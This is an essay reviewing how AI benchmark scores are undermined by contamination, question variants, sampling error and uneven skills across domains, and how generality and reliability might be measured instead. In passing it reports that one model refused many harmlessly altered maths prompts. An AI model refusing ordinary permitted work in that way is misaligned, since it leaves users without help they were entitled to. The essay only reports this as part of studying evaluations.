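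Other tests look for the memorised text itself. In a completion test, the model receives the first part of a question, and the researchers check whether it can write the rest. This test can wrongly report contamination. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measured how often this happens in seven small models, using AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. Up to 13% of the problems set off a false alarm when the models received the first 80% of each problem, but none did when they received 60% or less. Many AIME problems end with nearly the same words, so a model can often guess the last few without having seen the problem.

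Tests for contamination can also miss it. Some detectors measure the probability a model assigns to the exact wording of a question, on the theory that it assigns higher probability to text it has seen before. *DVD* (2026) shows that these detectors do badly if the training data contained the same problem with different names and numbers, because such small changes greatly alter the probabilities.

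*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter check. The researchers gave each of four base models, which simply continue a text, a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the input. One reproduced a programming problem with its original misspelling of "example". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, options and reference answer all matched.

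| Base model | GPQA questions reproduced | GSM8K questions reproduced | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 34.6% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, falls from first place to last when the reproduced questions are marked wrong. The last column is a harsh estimate of ability, since a model might have solved some of the questions it had memorised without having seen them before. But a model may also have memorised questions that it did not write out, so the test can understate memorisation.

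Contamination can also enter at later stages of training. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks done at a computer terminal and checked by hidden tests. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that the model Kimi K3.1 stated rules from those hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor never did. The model might have guessed some of these rules. For example, in a task about harmonising a tune, the hidden test checked the ranges of the four voices, and textbooks give fairly standard ranges. But when the auditors edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, the model kept following the rule, which is hard to explain as guessing.

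The leading closed systems are harder to test because their developers don't release the base versions. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on a tax-law test at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher on one of the tasks, at 95% against 86%. This fits with leaked questions raising scores, but Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and better at most things. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill in hidden parts of test questions that a reader couldn't work out from the rest. All three succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions, so they had probably seen some of the old material.

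A modest leak of exam questions can't explain a near-perfect mark. Suppose that a third of GPQA Diamond had leaked, about the share of the main GPQA set that ERNIE reproduced, and that Gemini 4 Argon recited every leaked answer. To reach its score of 96.4%, it would still have had to get nearly 95% of the other questions right. For its success rate on unseen questions to be no better than the experts' 81%, about four-fifths of the exam would have to have leaked. A leak that large is possible, because a test often circulates as a single file, and ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval.

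The best way to deal with contamination is to set new questions and keep them private. FrontierMath does both. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that the benchmark's 350 problems were written for it and that only 12 are public. However, OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and at the time of that evaluation it had the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems in the lower tiers and 30 of the 50 in the hardest tier. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 98% on the hardest tier, which would mean only about one wrong answer. Unless OpenAI's access has widened since that evaluation, Astra must have solved nearly all the problems in that tier whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

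*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) provides evidence from outside the companies. In April and May 2026, 49 research mathematicians contributed questions to a new 100-question benchmark. They concluded that questions written like exercises on published research had reached their limits as a test of the best models, though they still worked for all other models. The research behind the questions was public, so the models may have read it, but a human expert would have read it too.

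### Old questions with new numbers

Researchers can alter old questions instead of writing new ones. A variant changes a question's wording, names or numbers but keeps the underlying task the same. If a model has only memorised an answer, it should fail once the numbers change.

The best-known study of this kind is GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024). It turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and made 50 variants of each. All 25 models tested did worse on the variants, and adding one clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. The paper concluded that the models could not genuinely reason, and people still cite it as proof.

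The statistics did not fully support the conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, taking into account that 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent problems, and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of those 8 cases. Mistakes in multiplying larger numbers show that a model is bad at arithmetic, not that it memorised the original problem. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of four other prompt formats. But with only 100 original problems, a small, real drop could easily fail to reach significance, so the retest weakens the original claim without showing that the other 12 models were unaffected.

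Those were small open models that are now old. Studies of newer ones disagree somewhat. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), every model tested on GSM-Symbolic still did worse than on the original problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and made increasingly severe changes to them. The stronger models coped with most changes of wording and format, and only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added irrelevant material. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared how up to 21 models did on original and reworded questions from six benchmarks, including GSM8K. Some models got the original right and failed most of the rewordings, but the opposite also happened on every benchmark. The original wording gave models no systematic advantage, which is hard to reconcile with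 the idea that they had mostly memorized it.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) altered the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways, such as spelling words backwards or weaving the text of two problems together, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts. The five open models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%.

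The two resilient models' results are good evidence that they don't depend on problems looking familiar. They are weaker evidence against contamination, because Golikov and colleagues deliberately kept the numbers and answers unchanged. A model that had memorised a problem could decode the text, recognise the problem and recall the answer.

### Buying skill with practice

A system can also be overprepared without having seen the questions. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a system's skill at a task depends on its intelligence, what its designers built into it, and how much experience they gave it. With enough built-in knowledge or experience, designers can produce almost any level of skill at a task they have chosen in advance. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its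 starting knowledge and experience. By that definition, an exam mark is weak evidence of intelligence unless we also know how much preparation went into it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, made a similar point in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said today's models are like the first student, but more so, because developers train them on all the past contest problems they can collect and then generate more.

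The first student earned his marks by solving contest problems, and he can solve new ones too. If models are like him, they have the ability that the exam directly tests, but that ability is weaker evidence of other abilities than the exam argument assumes. For example, Huan and colleagues' imitation-trained model got better at mathematics and worse at following instructions.

Heavy preparation can also give a system a skill so narrow that it hardly extends beyond the exam. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a test of this called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. The change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the modifications may have made the tasks harder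 for anyone, and without human scores there is no way to tell how much. Both models still solved most of the modified tasks, so perhaps a fifth of their original success depended on the familiar version of the task.

A defender of the exam argument could reasonably reply to Chollet that if a developer can train a system in nearly every skill, the system can do nearly everything, and its employer won't care how it learned. That reply is correct under definitions of AGI that depend only on performance, such as OpenAI's. It fails under Chollet's own definition, and it fails in practice on tasks that no developer thought to prepare for. An exam with a published syllabus and decades of past papers is a very poor place to look for such tasks.

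### Why exams work on people

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a pupil understands what a haiku is. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will give a wrong definition and write haikus that are wrong in the same way. The teacher can find this out with one or two questions, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this argument. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that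 agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept, even though S may be a tiny part of X.

That guarantee covers only the interpretations in F_h. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can hold. If F_l includes some f that agrees with f\* on every question in S but differs from it elsewhere, a model can pass the exam and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. They show that keystones are valid for models if F_l = F_h, though it would be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h.

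The argument is valid, but it shows only that a machine's exam mark needs a further assumption to support it, which is automatically true of people. It doesn't show that any model misunderstands anything. To test whether the assumption is true of models, the researchers gave seven of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, tasks on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept. If the definition was right, the model then had to recognise examples of the concept, produce one under given constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

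The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of the editing tasks. They were wrong on about 27% of the questions that asked them to recognise examples, where guessing would be wrong on half. The published failure rate for these questions is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and, when asked, said that they did not.

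A second experiment used questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them and later marked its own answers. About 31% of the marks differed from what they should have been, which is 0.62 on the scale where 1 means guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also accept its own wrong answers. But they count every mismatch as a failure to understand, and some may be slips.

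Reciting a definition is also a poor test of understanding, even for people. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. The researchers anticipated this and also tried requiring several correct classifications before counting a model as passing, but the models' later answers were only modestly better. A bigger weakness is that no group of people did the same tasks, so the claim that people who understood the concepts would have succeeded rests on the researchers' reading of individual failures. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

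Elite exams seldom test definitions. A GPQA or AIME question already requires the candidate to apply a concept, so this experiment doesn't directly undermine those marks. But a short final answer can also fail as a keystone. In a problem from the 2024 olympiad, a snail called Turbo must cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns with 2,022 hidden monsters, and the candidate must find how many attempts it needs to be sure of succeeding. The answer is 3, which is so surprising that a person who gives it has almost certainly found the strategy. Epoch AI gave the problem to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think ten times. It answered 3 four times, and its reasoning was completely wrong every time. The problem was public before the model's training data ended, so the model may have memorized the answer.

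Those four attempts would have earned full credit on the AIME but not at the olympiad. So a gold-medal score awarded by the olympiad's own coordinators, such as Google's in 2025, is better evidence than a perfect AIME score, even though the olympiad has far fewer problems.

### Thirty questions, or six

The number of questions limits what a mark can show, even if nothing has leaked and every correct answer reflects real understanding. Each exam is a sample of the questions examiners might have set. If a system would get a proportion p of all such questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

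The AIME has two 15-problem versions a year, so most published results cover 30 problems. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is about 2.1 points. A 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, so a score of 90% on the AIME is compatible with a true rate from 79% to nearly 100%. Running the model on the same problems many times doesn't help much, because it averages out luck in the answers but not in the choice of problems.

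The formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score. A system that solves 95% of AIME-style problems has about a one in five chance of getting all 30 right (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), so GPT-5.2's 100% on the 2025 problems doesn't mean it never fails at such problems.

However, sampling error hardly affects the comparison with experts on GPQA Diamond. At a score of 96%, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the best systems score about 15 points above the higher of the two expert baselines.

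Mistakes in the exam also matter near the top of the scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept getting wrong. In 30 of 32 cases from CMT-Benchmark, a set of physics problems, the error was in the benchmark, and in the other 2 it was the model's. Poor construct validity can therefore make a score understate ability as well as overstate it, and mistakes in GPQA may account for some of the last few points missing from a system's score.

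An exam can also have the wrong spread of difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues this about the gold medals that Google and OpenAI systems won in July 2025, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems the systems solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The one they failed was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. An olympiad usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 olympiad had no problem rated between 25 and 50.

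Earlier systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025 Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. So the five solutions showed little new, and failing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. We would have learned much more from an exam with problems rated 30, 35 and 40, whatever the result.

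Epoch AI did find one real advance, which was in reliability. Each system could submit only one solution to each problem, and nobody can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, yet all five proofs were complete and had no errors. Epoch AI's article is right about the olympiad, but it dates from August 2025, and the harder problems Epoch AI called for have since come from elsewhere.

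### How much of the premise survives

For the leading systems, most of the stronger premise still holds, at least for mathematics. Leaked answers can't explain success on the questions from Leipzig or on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI did not have, and lucky final answers can't explain five complete proofs. Some recent results also go beyond any exam or answer key. Kelly and colleagues mention, for example, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, made with the help of AI.

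The case for science is less direct. GPQA has been public since 2023, at least one recent base model has memorised a third of the main set, and, unlike the AIME, it does not get a new edition each year. The leading systems would probably still beat the experts on new questions of the same kind, though by an unknown margin, because their lead is so large that much of the exam would have to have leaked to account for it.

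The same mark deserves much less trust when it comes from a less well-known model. Before the correction for leaked questions, ERNIE-5.5-Flash had the best average of its group, and nobody could have told from its scores that it could recite most of GSM8K. Without any result on new questions, a GPQA or AIME mark is weak evidence even of skill at science or mathematics.

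## Measuring how even a system is across domains

A high mark in mathematics, even an honestly earned one, measures only part of what a system can do. Judging how general the system is requires testing it in other domains too and summarizing the results. The word "general" does not distinguish between three possible summaries: the best score, the average score and the evenness of the scores. Suppose one system scores 60 in each of two domains and another scores 100 and 20. Both average 60, but the first is more even and the second has the higher best score.

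An exam mark used as evidence of general intelligence is usually a system's best score, which doesn't show how even the system is across domains, the quality in question when people call it jagged. Evenness isn't enough alone either, because a system with equally low scores in every domain would be perfectly even but useless. Most proposals therefore combine level and evenness in a single number, though they differ over how much a weakness should lower it.

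### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult and turns that definition into a score from 0% to 100%. Its domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis of test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

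The framework adds up scores from ten domains, each worth ten points, which is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
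| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
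| Speed | React to a signal, or do simple sums quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 has full marks in the domains closest to school exams and much lower marks in most of the others. Its three points for speed come from reading, writing and simple arithmetic, with none for any kind of reaction time. On retrieval, it scored four out of six for producing ideas fluently and zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. It scored zero on all three forms of long-term memory storage that the framework tests.

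Developers partly make up for these gaps by putting a long record of earlier work into the model's input, as a substitute for memory, and by giving the model a search engine, which reduces invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that these create a brittle illusion of generality. For example, a long input takes a lot of computation to process, and the researchers expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

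The framework is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can try the tasks on a system and grade the results, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the score hard to inflate by training on the questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals. Nobody is responsible for keeping the scores up to date, either. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, still used the scores from 2025. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence in September and noted that it had not yet been tested on several of the dimensions they cover. So the 57% describes a system more than a year old, and the newest systems have no comparable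 figure.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide a severe weakness. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores.

### Making weaknesses count

An arithmetic mean lets a strength pay for a weakness, point for point. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain, and that a measure should therefore charge more for a serious weakness. He replaces the arithmetic mean with the generalised mean of the scores s₁ to sₙ:

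M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a strong domain can make up for a weak one. At p = 1, the combined score is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls further, the combined score approaches the lowest score.

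For the scores 100 and 20, the arithmetic mean is 120/2 = 60, the geometric mean is √(100 × 20) ≈ 44.7 and the harmonic mean is 2/(1/100 + 1/20) ≈ 33.3. For 60 and 60, every one of these means is 60. Fourati doesn't choose between the exponents. His coherence score is the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1:

Coherence = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence |
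|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 44.7 | 33.3 | 45 |
| 100 and 0 | 50 | about 0 | about 0 | 12 |

A zero lowers the average so much because the geometric mean multiplies by it and the harmonic mean divides by it. To avoid multiplying or dividing by zero, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny value, in effect a millionth of full marks.

GPT-5 has one zero, for memory storage. Its score falls from 58% at p = 1 to 50% at p = 0.5 and 16% at p = 0, and is close to zero for most negative exponents. The average over the whole range is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, and the published 57% would give a coherence score of 23%.) Nearly all of the 24% comes from positive exponents. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would average only about 38%.

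The 24% therefore depends heavily on one domain. Fourati also simulated a future system identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%. This raises the ordinary average by only three points, but by his formula, using the published scores, coherence rises from 23% to about 54%. The floor matters nearly as much. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points out of ten, so a system that scores zero could still have a small ability. Raising the floor from a millionth to 1% would give GPT-5 a coherence of about 36%. The theory of human abilities gives no reason to prefer either floor.

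Coherence also combines how even a system's scores are with how high they are. A system that scored 24% in every domain would be perfectly even, but it would have the same coherence score as GPT-5, which has full marks in two domains. Coherence therefore can't distinguish the two systems, even if they differ in generality.

To support his measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But percentages from different tests are not on a common scale, so a near match is weak evidence for the measure. There is also no near match in his second study for Gemini 3 Pro, which has a coherence score of 67% and an ARC-AGI-2 score of 31%.

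That study applied the formula to 17 benchmarks that Google had used to compare Gemini 3 Pro with three other models. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 67%, not far below its ordinary average of 72%. The formula made more difference to the lower-scoring models. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3), mainly because of a real gap that the arithmetic mean hid. GPT-5.1 scored only 3.5% on a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, while Claude scored 36.2%.

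The score was 67% on the second set of tests, up from 24% a few months earlier, because the second set included no scores of zero. None of its 17 tests required a system to remember anything from one day to the next. The increase therefore does not show that AI moved from 24% to 67% of general intelligence. Fourati likewise writes that no such percentage can reflect progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential faculty.

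A deeper problem is that the harmonic mean doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. GPT-5.1's lowest score on the 17 benchmarks was 1%, on a collection of very hard contest problems called MathArena Apex. Without that one test, its harmonic mean would rise from about 11 to 28. But most people would score near zero on those problems too, so the 1% doesn't show the same weakness as a 1% on an easy test would.

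### Solving everything up to a point

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure of this evenness before the current generation of models. It defines a fully general agent as one that can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails at everything harder. On this definition, a system can be general without being very capable, like an assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else.

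In their example, two agents each answer 24 questions from six tasks and get 15 right. The second agent is more general, which is clear when the questions are sorted by difficulty. It is consistently good at easy questions of every kind and does much worse on harder ones, while the first makes mistakes at every level of difficulty and never solves a question from one of the four subjects covered. Yet the variance between tasks, the usual measure of evenness, is lower for the first agent, because it gets something right on every task and the second gets nothing right on two.

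To calculate this, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot ψ(h), the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent gets right. The agent's capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, and its generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread. The spread is small when the agent goes abruptly from success to failure as difficulty rises, and large when its successes and failures are scattered over many levels. For example, if there are ten levels of difficulty, a system that solves everything on the first five and nothing above them has a capability of 5, and so does a system that solves half of the problems on every level. The first is as general as a system can be, and the second is far less general.

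On letter-series puzzles, one program was more capable but less general than a human participant. On another benchmark, however, simple learning programs were more general than people of about the same capability.

An elite exam tests only the difficult end of this curve. People who design tests for humans usually leave out very easy questions, because everyone gets them right and they don't help distinguish between candidates. That does little harm when the candidates are adults who can clearly do easy things. But anyone who infers general intelligence from a machine's exam score is assuming that the machine can do easy things too, which a GPQA Diamond score of 96% doesn't measure.

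### Easy mistakes, then and now

The classic evidence on easy questions comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from three families, the newest of which were versions of GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing information such as lists and schedules. After studying what people find hard, they scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 by the percentage of average people they expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 rates about 35, and unscrambling "efe" rates 18.

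All the models made more errors on questions that people found harder, so human difficulty helped predict where they would fail. But they had almost no range of difficulty in which they were fully reliable, and they failed some very simple questions while solving some very hard ones. The one exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions, where it was almost perfect. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even at the easiest level. Later models declined fewer questions than early ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

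Uneven performance was a serious problem for users, who judge what a system can do partly by what they have seen it do. Someone who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers won't think to check whether it can add 3,913 and 92.

The finding mostly no longer holds, at least in that form. The best models now get nearly all of the easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam right on a single attempt. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* revisited a language test on which an earlier study had found that people did reasonably well and models made errors. OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-5 had perfect scores. People did well only if they could look back at the statements; otherwise they did worse than a range of models.

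AI systems still fail at some tasks that people can do, but new examples don't last long. In 2026 ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on puzzle environments that people can solve. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the neutral harness. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to AGI Society. A particular failure cited as proof that machines lack general intelligence may therefore be out of date. A series of such failures is better evidence, because it suggests that a current system has other, undiscovered weaknesses.

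### Is human difficulty the right scale?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow difficulty to be rated either by properties of the problem itself, such as its size or the working memory it should require, or by other agents' results on it. Zhou and colleagues chose properties that matched what people find hard.

The tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, so a question about the letters inside a word can be harder for a model than for a child. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of GPT-4's lost points in reading and writing to this. It is arguably unfair to count such a question as easy for a model, just as it would be unfair to count a 50-digit sum as easy for a person because a calculator can do it.

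But a difficulty scale fitted to the machine would be worse. If "difficult" meant whatever a given system fails at, every system would solve everything up to its limit and nothing beyond it, and so would count as perfectly general. The scale therefore has to be independent of the system being tested. Human difficulty is the natural choice for testing whether a machine can do what people can do, which is the standard in most definitions of AGI, and for helping users predict mistakes. It is a poor choice for comparing two machines or for studying intelligence apart from its human form. It also changes with test conditions, as the rereading experiment shows.

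### Who chooses the domains?

Any score that sums up a system's profile depends on a list of domains, and the choice of list can affect the score more than the system's abilities do. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good defence of their list because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, psychologists had settled its structure beforehand, so a developer can't pass by picking the domains in which its system is strong. Commercial indexes lack this protection. Artificial Analysis, for example, groups the tests in its main index into knowledge work, coding, science and "general", which suits customers choosing a model but doesn't follow any theory of the mind.

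Still, psychological theory doesn't fully settle which domains to test. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains in the wider theory because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains: quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, plus sensory and motor skills. A chatbot would presumably do badly on sensory and motor skills, but GPT-5's worst weakness would hardly show because the list has no separate domain for memory.

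*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a third list, also with ten entries: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It leaves out speed, which makes up a tenth of the score under Hendrycks and colleagues, because speed partly depends on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also treat workarounds differently. They test a system together with its tools and count what it accomplishes by any method, though they acknowledge that this makes the result depend on the harness. They might therefore give a model credit for memory if it keeps good notes in a file, while Hendrycks and colleagues might call the same notes a contortion.

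Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one possible choice, and other weights can change the score substantially. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together had half of the weight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 68%. If memory storage had 30% of the weight, it would fall to 44%. The coherence score is far more sensitive than the ordinary average to how the domains are divided. If the two memory domains were combined into one, in which GPT-5 would score 20%, its ordinary average would rise by four points, to 61%, but its coherence score would rise from 23% to about 54%.

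Splitting domains has the opposite effect. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 5% under the geometric mean of the domain's five skills, because the model scored zero on inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback. He concludes that the domain scores are inflated. But any person or machine will score zero on some part of a domain that is divided finely enough, so the 5% may reflect the division more than the model's reasoning ability.

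Human factor analysis is also an incomplete source of domains, because it can't detect an ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree, just as factor analysis of models can't detect a weakness they all share. If machines lack such an ability, a test of AGI should look for it, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will be on the list.

### Would a person pass?

The simplest check on any of these measures is to apply it to people. Ordinary unevenness puts the coherence score only slightly below the average. Someone with 100% in five domains and 50% in the other five would average 75% and have a coherence score of about 71%. A missing ability lowers the score far more. A scholar, deaf from birth, who scored nothing for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would get 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure and 38% on Fourati's. Nobody would take the 38%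 as a judgement on the scholar's intelligence. So a very low coherence score can't by itself show that a system isn't generally intelligent. One also has to ask which ability is missing and what depends on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold for AGI at 100%, which they say means mastery of everything tested, not merely a college degree. Most graduates would lose points somewhere, perhaps on calculus or on judging which of two notes is higher.

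Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what percentage of those people a system beats on each of the ten faculties, rather than a single total. One milestone is to score above the median on all ten, which is much harder than matching an average person. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, roughly the usual figure for human ability tests, a person's chance of being above the median on all of n faculties is 1/(n + 1), so only one adult in eleven would manage it on all ten. Almost nobody would reach the higher milestone, the 99th percentile on all ten.

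These milestones are still useful for describing a system, and Burnell and colleagues do not claim that a person has to reach them to be intelligent. They would be too strict as requirements for general intelligence, because a gifted but uneven person would fail. It would be fairer to ask whether a system's profile is more uneven than people's usually are. The ten-domain score lacks that comparison. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including the one behind this score, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without human profiles, nobody can tell how unusual GPT-5's profile is.

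## Getting the same task right every time

A score in one domain is an average over many questions, so very different systems can have the same score. One system that scores 97% in arithmetic may solve the same 97 questions out of 100 every time and never solve the other three. Another may be able to solve all 100 but get any of them wrong about once in 33 attempts. A user could learn to avoid the three questions the first system always fails, but has no way to avoid the second system's errors because they could occur on any question.

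Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A test that allows one attempt at each question can't distinguish a model that reliably answers correctly from one that does so only sometimes, but repeating the questions can.

### Counting repeated attempts

Suppose a system has a chance p of getting a particular task right on one attempt, and its attempts don't affect one another. Then:

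- pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt, is p.
- pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- pass^k, the chance of success on all k attempts, is pᵏ.

To score a whole test, evaluators calculate the measure for each task and average the results. The pass@k measure suits work whose answers can be checked, such as code with automatic tests, because the user can discard the failures and keep a success. The pass^k measure suits work in which every attempt must succeed, such as answering customers.

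| Chance of success on one attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 85% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 19% |
| 50% | 94% | 6% | 0.002% |

When a system succeeds at a task only some of the time, pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k increases, so the gap between them depends on the evaluator's choice of k as well as on the system.

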